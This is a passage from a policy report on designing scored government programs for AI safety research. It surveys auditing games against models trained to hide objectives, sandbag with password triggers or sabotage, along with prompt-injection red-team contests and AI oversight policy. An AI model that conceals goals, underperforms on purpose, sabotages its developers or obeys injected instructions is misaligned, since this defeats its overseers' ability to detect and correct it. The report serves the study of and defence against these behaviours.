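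Small samples also make measured rates uncertain. Nine of AISI's 43 runs were unsanctioned, or 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. If a training method halved the rate, another 43 runs could easily show no improvement. That is a reason to pay for more runs, which is the kind of expense IARPA's testing budgets exist to cover.

A team that studies what happens inside a model without a set target can nearly always report something interesting, so its funder may struggle to tell slow progress from none. An advocate of IARPA's approach could argue that a target and a deadline would force such a team to drop its weaker ideas sooner. But a manager who sets targets years ahead may well choose the wrong ones if nobody yet knows which parts of the research will become useful.

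Cotra goes further and argues that the whole field is at an earlier stage. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, so outside investigators should first produce much more evidence by forming hypotheses and looking for creative ways to test them. If Cotra is right, a program with fixed exams would be premature for that risk but could still suit narrower problems.

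### Safety problems by how well they can be scored

The five arguments apply to different problems with very different force. The table starts with the problems that suit a scored program best.

| Basis for a score | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators know the right answer | Finding a planted trojan; finding a known incident in a set of transcripts | Real cases may differ from the known ones |
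| Evaluators can count the conduct | Cheating on tasks; unsanctioned actions in a hacking test | The model may behave differently when it notices the test |
| Evaluators have a proxy | Whether written reasoning reveals shortcuts; whether AI is nearing a dangerous level of capability | Pressure to improve the proxy can separate it from what matters |
| Experts have to judge | Whether a well-behaved model has a hidden aim; whether catastrophic risk is low | Nobody knows how often the experts are wrong |

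IARPA's usual cycle could handle safety problems that have known answers, or that involve conduct that can be counted, with little change. Problems measured by proxy need a second, independent measure from the start and a manager willing to replace a metric once teams have learned to satisfy it. Where only expert judgment is available, several teams could still compete, but a manager would have no sound basis for cutting one at the end of a phase.

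A problem can move up the table when somebody invents a way to measure it. Evidence of evaluation awareness was mostly anecdotal until researchers collected transcripts of known origin and asked models which came from evaluations and which from real use. For problems that still depend on judgment, an agency could therefore pay researchers to invent a measure before paying anyone to improve scores.

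## Ways to measure safety without a natural answer key

When nobody knows the right answers, a program manager needs another way to score results. Researchers can create answers by planting flaws in models. They can also have attackers test a defense, or wait to see whose forecasts were right. Failing that, they can ask reviewers to judge a written argument or check a mathematical proof.

### Planted flaws and auditing games

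In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. A TrojAI detector only had to estimate the probability that a trojan was present, but an auditing team often has to identify the model's hidden objective.

Anthropic ran the best-known game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to please reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training, and to conceal this aim. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model learned 52 false beliefs about what the graders reward, for example that they score recipes higher for including chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. Four teams had three days to find the objective. The three that could examine the weights and search the training data succeeded, while the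 fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

With only four teams, it is hard to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. The training data also revealed a lot, because it included documents describing the false beliefs. Outside auditors of commercial models can rarely search such data.

People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so later studies often use AI agents as auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, one agent found seven of ten planted behaviors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. The agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone and in 58% with the best tool, which has a second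 AI write many pieces of text for the model to continue.

The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training to conceal the behavior.

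The UK's AISI set its auditors a harder task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately do worse on a test than they could. A red team prepared five models. Two of them imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the referee confirm that the hidden ability was real, because a sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task with the password than without it. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of these odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract false suspicion.

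A blue team of three or four auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. The only model it recommended deploying was a sandbagger. In a second phase, when the auditors had up to 80 more hours and could train the models, they classified two correctly. Work after the game showed that training on a single correct example of a task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The same training improved some honest models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

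Anthropic's auditors did much better against models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five correctly, but the automated auditor's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts but lost it when averaging over thousands of them. An agency that automated its audits to save money could lose evidence in the same way.

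### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Planted flaws can be too easy to find. Researchers usually plant one by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which leaves traces in the model's internal activity even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that an AI agent could use these traces to work out what 33 such models had been trained to do. The paper describes the traces as artificially strong compared with those left by realistic training, which mixes many kinds of data and goals.

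*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the method of planting a flaw in a model affects how easily tools can find it. (Researchers call a model with a planted flaw a "model organism.") The researchers used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success of four interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, still varied widely with the training method. Quirks that the researchers had worked into a model's original training were often among the hardest to find.

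Planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that some models with planted flaws had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation. Among 19 of the models with harmless quirks, one interpretability tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A program manager therefore can't correct for artificial flaws by assuming that real ones are always harder to find.

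Sometimes a planted flaw barely shows in the model's behavior. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller base model than the one in the main study. To pass, a model had to show its documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. An auditor who reported nothing unusual about one of the other six would have lost points, even though the report might have been correct.

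Some evidence suggests that success with planted behaviors carries over to natural ones. The agent that found seven of ten planted behaviors also found unplanned ones in Claude 4, including a tendency that Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. But Claude 4 was not trying to hide that tendency. A natural sandbagger might be easier to catch than AISI's, because it might reason openly about its strategy, or harder, because it might adapt to the auditors. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviors also helps with natural ones. The paper instead scores a tool by how much it helps an AI agent predict a model's behavior. Evaluators can check these predictions by running the model, without planting anything, but the method can't reveal an aim that never affects the behavior they test.

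Planted flaws are still the best available way to compare auditing tools, as long as evaluators plant them in several ways and publish the worst result along with the average.

### Contests with live attackers

A fixed set of attacks loses its value once developers have trained their models to resist it. In a red-team contest, people invent new attacks in response to the defenses they meet. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests for this reason. The paper is from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

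*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the lowest rate, 500 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

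*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a 27.1% success rate for indirect attacks in an earlier contest on the same platform. The drop does not show that models became safer. The later contest usually required the agent's final reply to contain no sign of the attack, so it excluded some attacks that would have counted as successes in the earlier contest. The organizers also changed the scenarios and the models, and calculated the rate per attempt instead of per user session.

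*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains why attack success rates are hard to compare. In one published comparison, researchers gave one attack method a single try per request but took the best of 392 answers for another. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the second method would have looked far better even if its individual tries were no more effective.

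Errors by the judge cause another problem, which more data cannot fix. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and an automated judge correctly grades about 80% of the answers from each. If the judge tends to miss successful attacks on one model and to count failed attacks on the other as successful, it could report success rates of 46% and 60% for two equally vulnerable models.

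Comparisons within one contest are more reliable than comparisons between contests. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names from participants, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. To compare contests over time, a program manager could enter the same older model in every round. If attackers succeeded twice as often against it as they had a year before, the manager would know that the attackers had improved or the rules had become easier, and could take that into account when judging the newer models' scores.

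A contest can prove that a defense fails, but attackers who find nothing may have lacked skill, time or a large enough prize. A contest also tests models against human attackers, so if the worry is that a model has a hidden aim of its own, somebody still has to find that aim.

### Forecasting tournaments

In ACE, IARPA's forecasting contest of 2011 to 2015, participants gave probabilities for events such as a leader losing office by a certain date, and could change them until the question closed. IARPA then graded them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. (ACE added up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles these figures for yes-or-no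 questions.)

The same rule can score auditors. The table applies it to the probabilities of sandbagging that AISI's blue team gave after each phase of its game.

| Model | Truth | Phase 1 | Squared error | Phase 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging (1) | 25% | 0.56 | 96% | 0.00 |
| Oak | Sandbagging (1) | 93% | 0.00 | 49% | 0.26 |
| Baobab | Honest (0) | 92% | 0.85 | 92% | 0.85 |
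| Maple | Honest (0) | 91% | 0.83 | 49% | 0.24 |
| Yew | Honest (0) | 95% | 0.90 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Brier score | | | **0.63** | | **0.45** |

The team improved between phases but would have done better by answering 50% every time. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities. The game's rules encouraged exaggeration, because a clear win required giving every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model no more than 50%. The Brier score removes that incentive. An auditor who believes a model is 75% likely to be sandbagging can expect a score of 0.19 by reporting 75%, and a worse score of 0.23 by reporting 95%.

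ACE's main result was that the right methods can make forecasts much more accurate. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, trained them in probability, and had many of them work in groups. It gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records and grouped the best forecasters, the "superforecasters", together. Philip Tetlock, one of the team's leaders, and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the competing teams. Tetlock was describing his own project, but IARPA had set the questions and scored the forecasts.

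ACE worked because it had hundreds of questions, most of which resolved within months. An AI catastrophe might be decades away, or happen only once. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Anyone could score these forecasts only if humanity survives, and the Brier scores would then be 0.00001 and 0.0009, a trivial difference for forecasts that disagree by a factor of eight.

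Forecasters can instead predict earlier events that bear on the risk, such as whether a new model will take unsanctioned actions in AISI's next hacking test. An agency would learn within months who was well calibrated, and could give those people's views on the larger risk more weight. This relies on the untested assumption that people who are good at predicting next year's test results also have special insight into an unprecedented event. An agency could also reward people for predicting what other experts will say, which gives quick scores, but an expert consensus can be wrong.

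A safety program could still make good use of forecasts. Before an expensive audit, the manager could ask each team to predict what the audit will find. A team that keeps predicting correctly probably understands the models better than one that can only explain the results afterward.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, for example that an AI assistant will not disclose patients' records at a certain hospital. This claim is broken into smaller ones, perhaps that the assistant can open only the current patient's file and that a filter checks every outgoing message. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, and independent reviewers look for overlooked hazards and weak steps in the argument. Regulators already require safety cases in fields such as nuclear power and offshore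 oil.

The method suits AI safety because it can combine kinds of evidence that have no common scale, as Anthropic's August risk report does.

But reviewers can be badly wrong. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had undermined work on the safety case. A company that has already decided to release a model could easily make the same mistake, and so could a reviewer it pays.

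An agency can measure parts of this process. It could give reviewers some safety cases with deliberate errors, such as a test that does not support the claim attached to it, and count how many they catch. It could also test individual claims, as Anthropic did after citing its alignment audits in a report as evidence that its models were unlikely to sabotage the company. Its saboteur game checked whether those audits could detect sabotage. The results supported relying on the audits to catch models that sabotage openly, but a safety case would need other evidence to rule out a model that conceals its aims.

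### Proofs about a model of the world

A mathematical proof could give stronger assurance of safety than a reviewer's judgment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or another checkable guarantee, that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. Safeguarded AI, a program of the British research agency ARIA, grew out of this approach.

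For an AI system that controls a drug pump, the world model describes how quickly a patient's body removes the drug, and the specification sets a maximum concentration in the blood. A proof could cover every sequence of doses the controller might choose, which testing cannot do. But a patient with failing kidneys may remove the drug more slowly than the world model allows, and then the proof does not apply. The specification could also be wrong, because a controller that never gives any drug stays below the maximum but leaves the patient untreated.

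No proof can establish that a specification captures what people want, so somebody has to judge whether it does. For the pump, that would be doctors and a medical regulator. In an IARPA-style program, the manager would write the specification and should get the future user to approve it before any team starts work. The manager could also pay a red team to look for cases in which a system meets the specification and still does harm.

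Formal guarantees fit IARPA's structure well once someone has specified what to prove, because a computer can check a proof and teams can compete to prove more with fewer assumptions. They work best for narrow systems in well-understood environments. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "has no hidden aims" that a verifier could apply to a large language model.

### A sketch of a program on hidden objectives

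An agency could combine several of these methods in one program. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose that an agency such as IARPA or DARPA build on TrojAI with a program in which red teams subvert models and blue teams audit them. They are mainly concerned with secret loyalties installed by an attacker, but a program on hidden objectives in general could use the same arrangement.

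The performers would write auditing software that estimates the probability that a model has a hidden objective, describes the objective in a sentence, and supplies prompts the evaluators can use to reproduce the behavior. For each phase, the evaluators' red team would prepare 100 models with hidden objectives, planted by several methods, and 100 without. Some of the clean models would have odd but harmless behaviors. Before using a model with a planted objective, the evaluators would check that it pursues the objective and has kept its general abilities. If only about half of the models passed, as in the AuditBench screening, the red team would have to train roughly twice as many.

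The main score would be the share of objectives that the software identifies correctly on its first guess, at a fixed rate of false positives. A Brier score would measure the accuracy of its probabilities. With 100 flawed models, a measured success rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a good team from a poor one. The targets below are illustrative.

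| | Phase 1 (18 months) | Phase 2 (12 months) | Phase 3 (12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | None | Red team trains models to deny their objectives | Red team also trains models to defeat the phase 2 software |
| Performers' software receives | The model and its original version | The model only | The model only |
| Target | 80% found, 10% false accusations | 80% found, 5% false | 80% found, 5% false |

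The evaluators would also run the phase 1 models again in every later phase, as a fixed point of comparison.

A group with no contact with the performers would prepare the holdout test, using new kinds of objectives and planting methods. The evaluators would run it once at the end of each phase and report the result separately. A second holdout set would contain natural cases, meaning unintended behaviors that developers had found in their own models but not yet published. This set would probably be small and would depend on the developers' cooperation, but it would provide the program's only direct evidence about flaws that nobody planted.

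Human auditors should check a sample of the models, because a human auditor caught two saboteur models that Anthropic's automated auditor missed. AISI's final game took up to 240 person-hours for five models. At that rate, a sample of 20 would take almost 1,000 person-hours.

A team that met every target would have shown that its software finds many kinds of planted objectives, even when a skilled opponent tries to hide them. That would leave open whether the software finds objectives that arise by themselves, and whether it works on a model capable enough to recognize the audit and behave well until it is over. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the software, which wrongly flags 5% of clean models, finds nothing. If the software detects 80% of natural objectives, as it did of planted ones, the buyer should lower that estimate to 2.3%. If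 it detects only 30%, the buyer should lower it only to 7.6%. The buyer could not tell from the program's main score which detection rate applies.

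## Intelligence agencies as customers for safety research

A program on hidden objectives would need a customer. IARPA plans with the intelligence agencies how each result will reach them, but the customer is involved much earlier, because it supplies the problem that the manager pitches. It can also supply realistic data, or at least tell the evaluators what real cases look like. At the end, the result needs a customer who wants to use it, because somebody has to maintain the software and train people to run it after the performers' contracts end.

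TrojAI had a well-defined problem but a weaker link to its customers. The evaluators made their own test models, and Reese and colleagues name no agency that adopted a detector. If an agency had tried the detectors on models it was considering buying, it could have reported which false alarms wasted its time, and the evaluators could have added similar cases to the next round.

### Who would use safety research

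IARPA's results sometimes help people outside the intelligence agencies. Its Open Source Indicators program looked in news feeds, web searches and other public data for early signs of events such as epidemics. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Success and Failure*, one of the program's teams, Harvard's HealthMap, alerted US health officials to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014, and those officials then started a relief effort.

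AI safety research has at least five possible customers, which differ most in what they can change.

| Possible customer | Use for the research | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | Checking a model before analysts rely on it | Which models it buys and how its staff use them |
| Another department, such as a health department | Checking a model before using it in public services | Which models it buys and how its staff use them |
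| AI company | Training and monitoring its own models | The models themselves |
| Regulator | Deciding what to require of companies | Companies' conduct, where the law gives it the power |
| The public | Protection from unsafe systems | Very little directly |

The public may have the most to lose, but it can't act as a customer in IARPA's sense, because people can't run a backdoor detector on a chatbot that sits on a company's servers. Reese and colleagues address their advice to any organization that uses AI in a critical role, a much wider group than the agencies IARPA serves. They recommend having a red team or certification body test models before use, and safeguards such as checking where a model came from and monitoring it in service.

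An intelligence agency is still the obvious customer for a program that closely copies IARPA. In 2026, the US government gave its intelligence agencies a larger role in evaluating AI models.

### The NSA's testing role

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's secret networks. A White House executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave it a central role in a new testing program. The order gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model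 with other trusted partners. The order does not authorize compulsory licensing.

An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), President Trump rejected that version hours before a planned signing, saying it might hinder the US lead in AI. Thirty days is enough time to run an existing test but not to invent a new one, so government testers need tools that researchers have already finished.

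The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models". Bennet (2026) reports in *Tim Kosiba* that this could mean using a company-hosted service, running a model in a government-controlled environment, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba named no companies and did not confirm that any had given the NSA an unreleased model.

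The program may have had more effect than "voluntary" suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei names no source for the rejections, but OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly confirmed that their researchers found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

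The testing program does not fund safety research. The White House order only tells the budget office to find out whether existing grants could go to applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days later, tells national security agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also tells officials, including the NSA's director, to form partnerships with AI companies, which may include joint security research that the companies can't do alone. But the memorandum sets no budget for this work, and neither document mentions IARPA.

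### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

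*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. This started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, which would end on February 12, 2027, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force is expected to produce a report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (AFP, 2026).

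The task force also agreed to commission the president's science advisers to study AI risk. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", the topic closest to the problem of hidden aims. Michael will build a system through which AI companies report breaches and other incidents. According to Stan, the meeting did not cover new laws or rules. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force is concentrating on using current law to make companies behave responsibly.

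Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) lists protocols, committees and the risk study as the results of the task force's first meeting. None of these is a research program that funds teams and sets tests for them to pass, although the study could recommend one. Clayton also oversees IARPA as head of its parent office, but that alone does not give IARPA a role in the task force.

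### The case for a classified customer

Intelligence agencies may have information about attackers that nobody else has. The White House memorandum directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. TrojAI's evaluators had to work out for themselves what an attacker might plant in a model. An agency that had caught a foreign government tampering with a model could tell evaluators what kind of trigger to imitate without revealing where it had found the original.

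When a developer won't hand over its model and an evaluator won't hand over its test, a classified facility could keep both the model and the test, if the developer trusts the government with its weights. The White House order tries to encourage that trust by requiring protections for companies' intellectual property, including against insiders. The NSA also has skilled staff. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency capable of red-teaming the top models. That is probably an exaggeration, since CAISI also tests models, but few public bodies employ as many experts in breaking into computer systems.

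Classified test questions are also very unlikely to appear in the web pages that companies collect for training, which removes one common cause of inflated scores. This does not solve evaluation awareness, because a model may recognize a test without having seen the questions.

The best argument for intelligence agencies as customers for backdoor detection is that they are obvious targets for sabotage, so they have reason to pay for a defense before most businesses see the need. IARPA funded TrojAI when backdoors were mainly an academic concern. The agencies' need has grown since then. The White House memorandum tells them to adapt commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, which puts them in the position of the buyer in TrojAI's threat model.

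### The case against a classified customer

Outsiders cannot check classified findings, and even a model's developer might not see them, because the NSA shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the NSA uses a benchmark that companies "can't see or contest" to decide which models to cover, according to Breaking Defense. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that classification may also let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. When Anthropic redacted METR's report, METR could at least disclose the redactions, whereas the public may never learn that a classified assessment exists. Researchers also can't repeat a classified test, find mistakes in it or repair the flaw it exposed.

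An intelligence agency can publish some of what it knows. After months of private talks about encryption, the NSA issued a public warning and guidance for companies sooner than they had expected, according to VandeHei. But the agency controls the timing, and outsiders cannot tell what it has held back.

Companies and foreign governments may also distrust findings from an intelligence agency. In 2013, The New York Times reported that leaked documents appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered a weakness in a random number generator that NIST had published as a standard. NIST then advised people to stop using it. A foreign government could reasonably doubt an NSA statement that an American model has no backdoor, since the agency might want a backdoor of its own. A company might worry that the agency would keep a flaw secret to exploit it. These doubts matter less when the method and the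 test are public, because anyone with access to the model can repeat the check.

An agency that badly wants capable AI may put safety second, and staff waiting for a new model may not welcome a detector that flags it. The White House memorandum calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets this as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption, and the privacy group EPIC criticizes the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The NSA is also an eager buyer. Its cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that take days or weeks "much faster", according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

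The memorandum also requires agencies, however, to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable, and analysts who depend on a model have good reason to want that. The NSA's reported willingness to slow models suggests that it will accept delay when a model threatens something it protects. But encryption is an easy case because protecting it is part of the NSA's job. A better test would be whether the agency would delay a model its own analysts wanted over concern that it might have a hidden aim.

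Even a cautious agency would care most about safety for its own purposes. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives. A perfectly steerable model could still do great harm on its operator's orders. The classified benchmark in the June order covers only hacking, so it would not catch a chatbot that gives patients dangerous medical advice. IARPA funds only research on intelligence problems. A government that relied on intelligence agencies for all its safety research would therefore neglect many harms to the public.

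### Open research for a secret customer

Research for intelligence agencies can be done openly. TrojAI served these agencies, yet IARPA released its data and results. Reese and colleagues describe the open datasets and public leaderboard as a deliberate strategy to involve outside researchers, and openness as a hallmark of IARPA's approach. An agency can use a published detector privately, keeping secret only which models it checks and what it finds.

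This arrangement has drawbacks. Attackers can study the published detectors too. If a detector fails on a real attack, the agency may be unable to tell its developers, who will keep improving their scores on planted trojans that don't reproduce the problem.

A program could reduce the second drawback by adding a small classified test, based on real attacks, to its open one. If a detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.95 on the open test and 0.70 on the classified test, publishing both numbers would show researchers that the planted trojans differ from real ones in some important way, without revealing how. Outsiders could check the first number but would have to trust the evaluators on the second. The evaluators would need to run the classified test only rarely to protect its contents.

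### Getting results into AI companies

An intelligence agency can usually use an IARPA result on its own. If HIATUS produces good software for recognizing authors, an analyst can start using it. Safety research on frontier models is different because private companies build the models and control their training. An agency can refuse to buy a model, restrict what it does or monitor it. But if researchers invent a training method that prevents hidden aims, the agency cannot apply it to a company's next model.

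An agency that uses a model through a company's hosted service may receive only the model's output text, and both of TrojAI's main detection methods need more than that. In that case, the agency would have to ask the company to run the detector and report the result, so the supplier would be inspecting its own product.

Before adopting a method, companies will also want to know that it works on a model as large as their current ones, and that it doesn't make the model noticeably less capable or much more expensive to train. University teams often work with smaller open models, as TrojAI's did, so a program could end with an excellent score but without the evidence a company needs. By then the company may also have changed its training process so much that the method no longer fits.

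A government can create demand through its contracts. The White House memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with temporary exceptions. An agency could similarly refuse to buy any model that had not passed a backdoor check. The memorandum also calls for contract terms that prevent a company from materially changing an AI system that national security staff depend on without the government's approval. Such terms help assurance because the agency keeps using the version it tested, but they could delay an urgent repair. Contracts also have limited reach, because a company could build a special version for the government and leave its public models unchanged.

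A program meant to make frontier models safer for everyone would therefore need AI companies as customers from the start. The manager could invite engineers from several companies to the first pitch and ask what evidence would persuade them to adopt a new method. In the last phase, the program could pay the best teams to try their methods on a current model inside a company. The evaluators should still write the tests, since a company has an interest in making them easy for its own models to pass. The manager could count a transition as complete only when a company uses the method on a model it releases. The company would need to disclose that use, which is easier to require in the original agreement than to obtain afterward.

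## AI safety institutes compared with IARPA

IARPA pays other organizations to do research, while an AI safety institute hires its own researchers to test companies' models. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), said that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has "over a hundred" technical experts. IARPA has far fewer program managers at any one time, and they direct research but don't do it themselves.

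A permanent staff can repeat the same measurement year after year. The AI Security Institute reports on its website that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A fixed-term program is poorly suited to tracking a trend like this. TrojAI changed its tasks so often that its scores from different years were hard to compare, and the program has since closed.

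AISI also develops ways of reducing risks, and its auditing game for sandbagging was as much research as testing. But its staff have to fit that work around testing a steady supply of new models.

### The UK institute's money and access

The British government set up the institute in 2023 with £100 million. It is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, which would add £40 million a year if spread over three years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

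However, funding does not guarantee access to unreleased models. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AISI. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

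Those fears soon looked reasonable. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US officials had checked them, on the grounds that both companies are American. Narayan reportedly lobbied against the policy, and on October 12 the UK government announced that AISI would keep its early access. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the institute was already evaluating the latest models by then. When asked whether the deal would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

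A law could make access to models more dependable. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. Such powers would probably work best on models that a company wants to sell in Britain. They would be much harder to enforce on a model that a company is still developing in California, and a company could respond by releasing its products later in Britain than elsewhere.

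### How the Alignment Project funds questions without a benchmark

AISI also funds outside researchers. One scheme made 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, about £4 million in total, for research on what happens when systems such as health care and energy grids come to depend on AI (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). The larger Alignment Project focuses on the AI systems themselves.

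Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported the fund's launch in summer 2025. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, also lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA as backers. The fund also offers researchers computing time, and its organizers invited investors to back startups working on alignment.

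Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. The first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026). About one in 13 succeeded, and the average grant was about £450,000.

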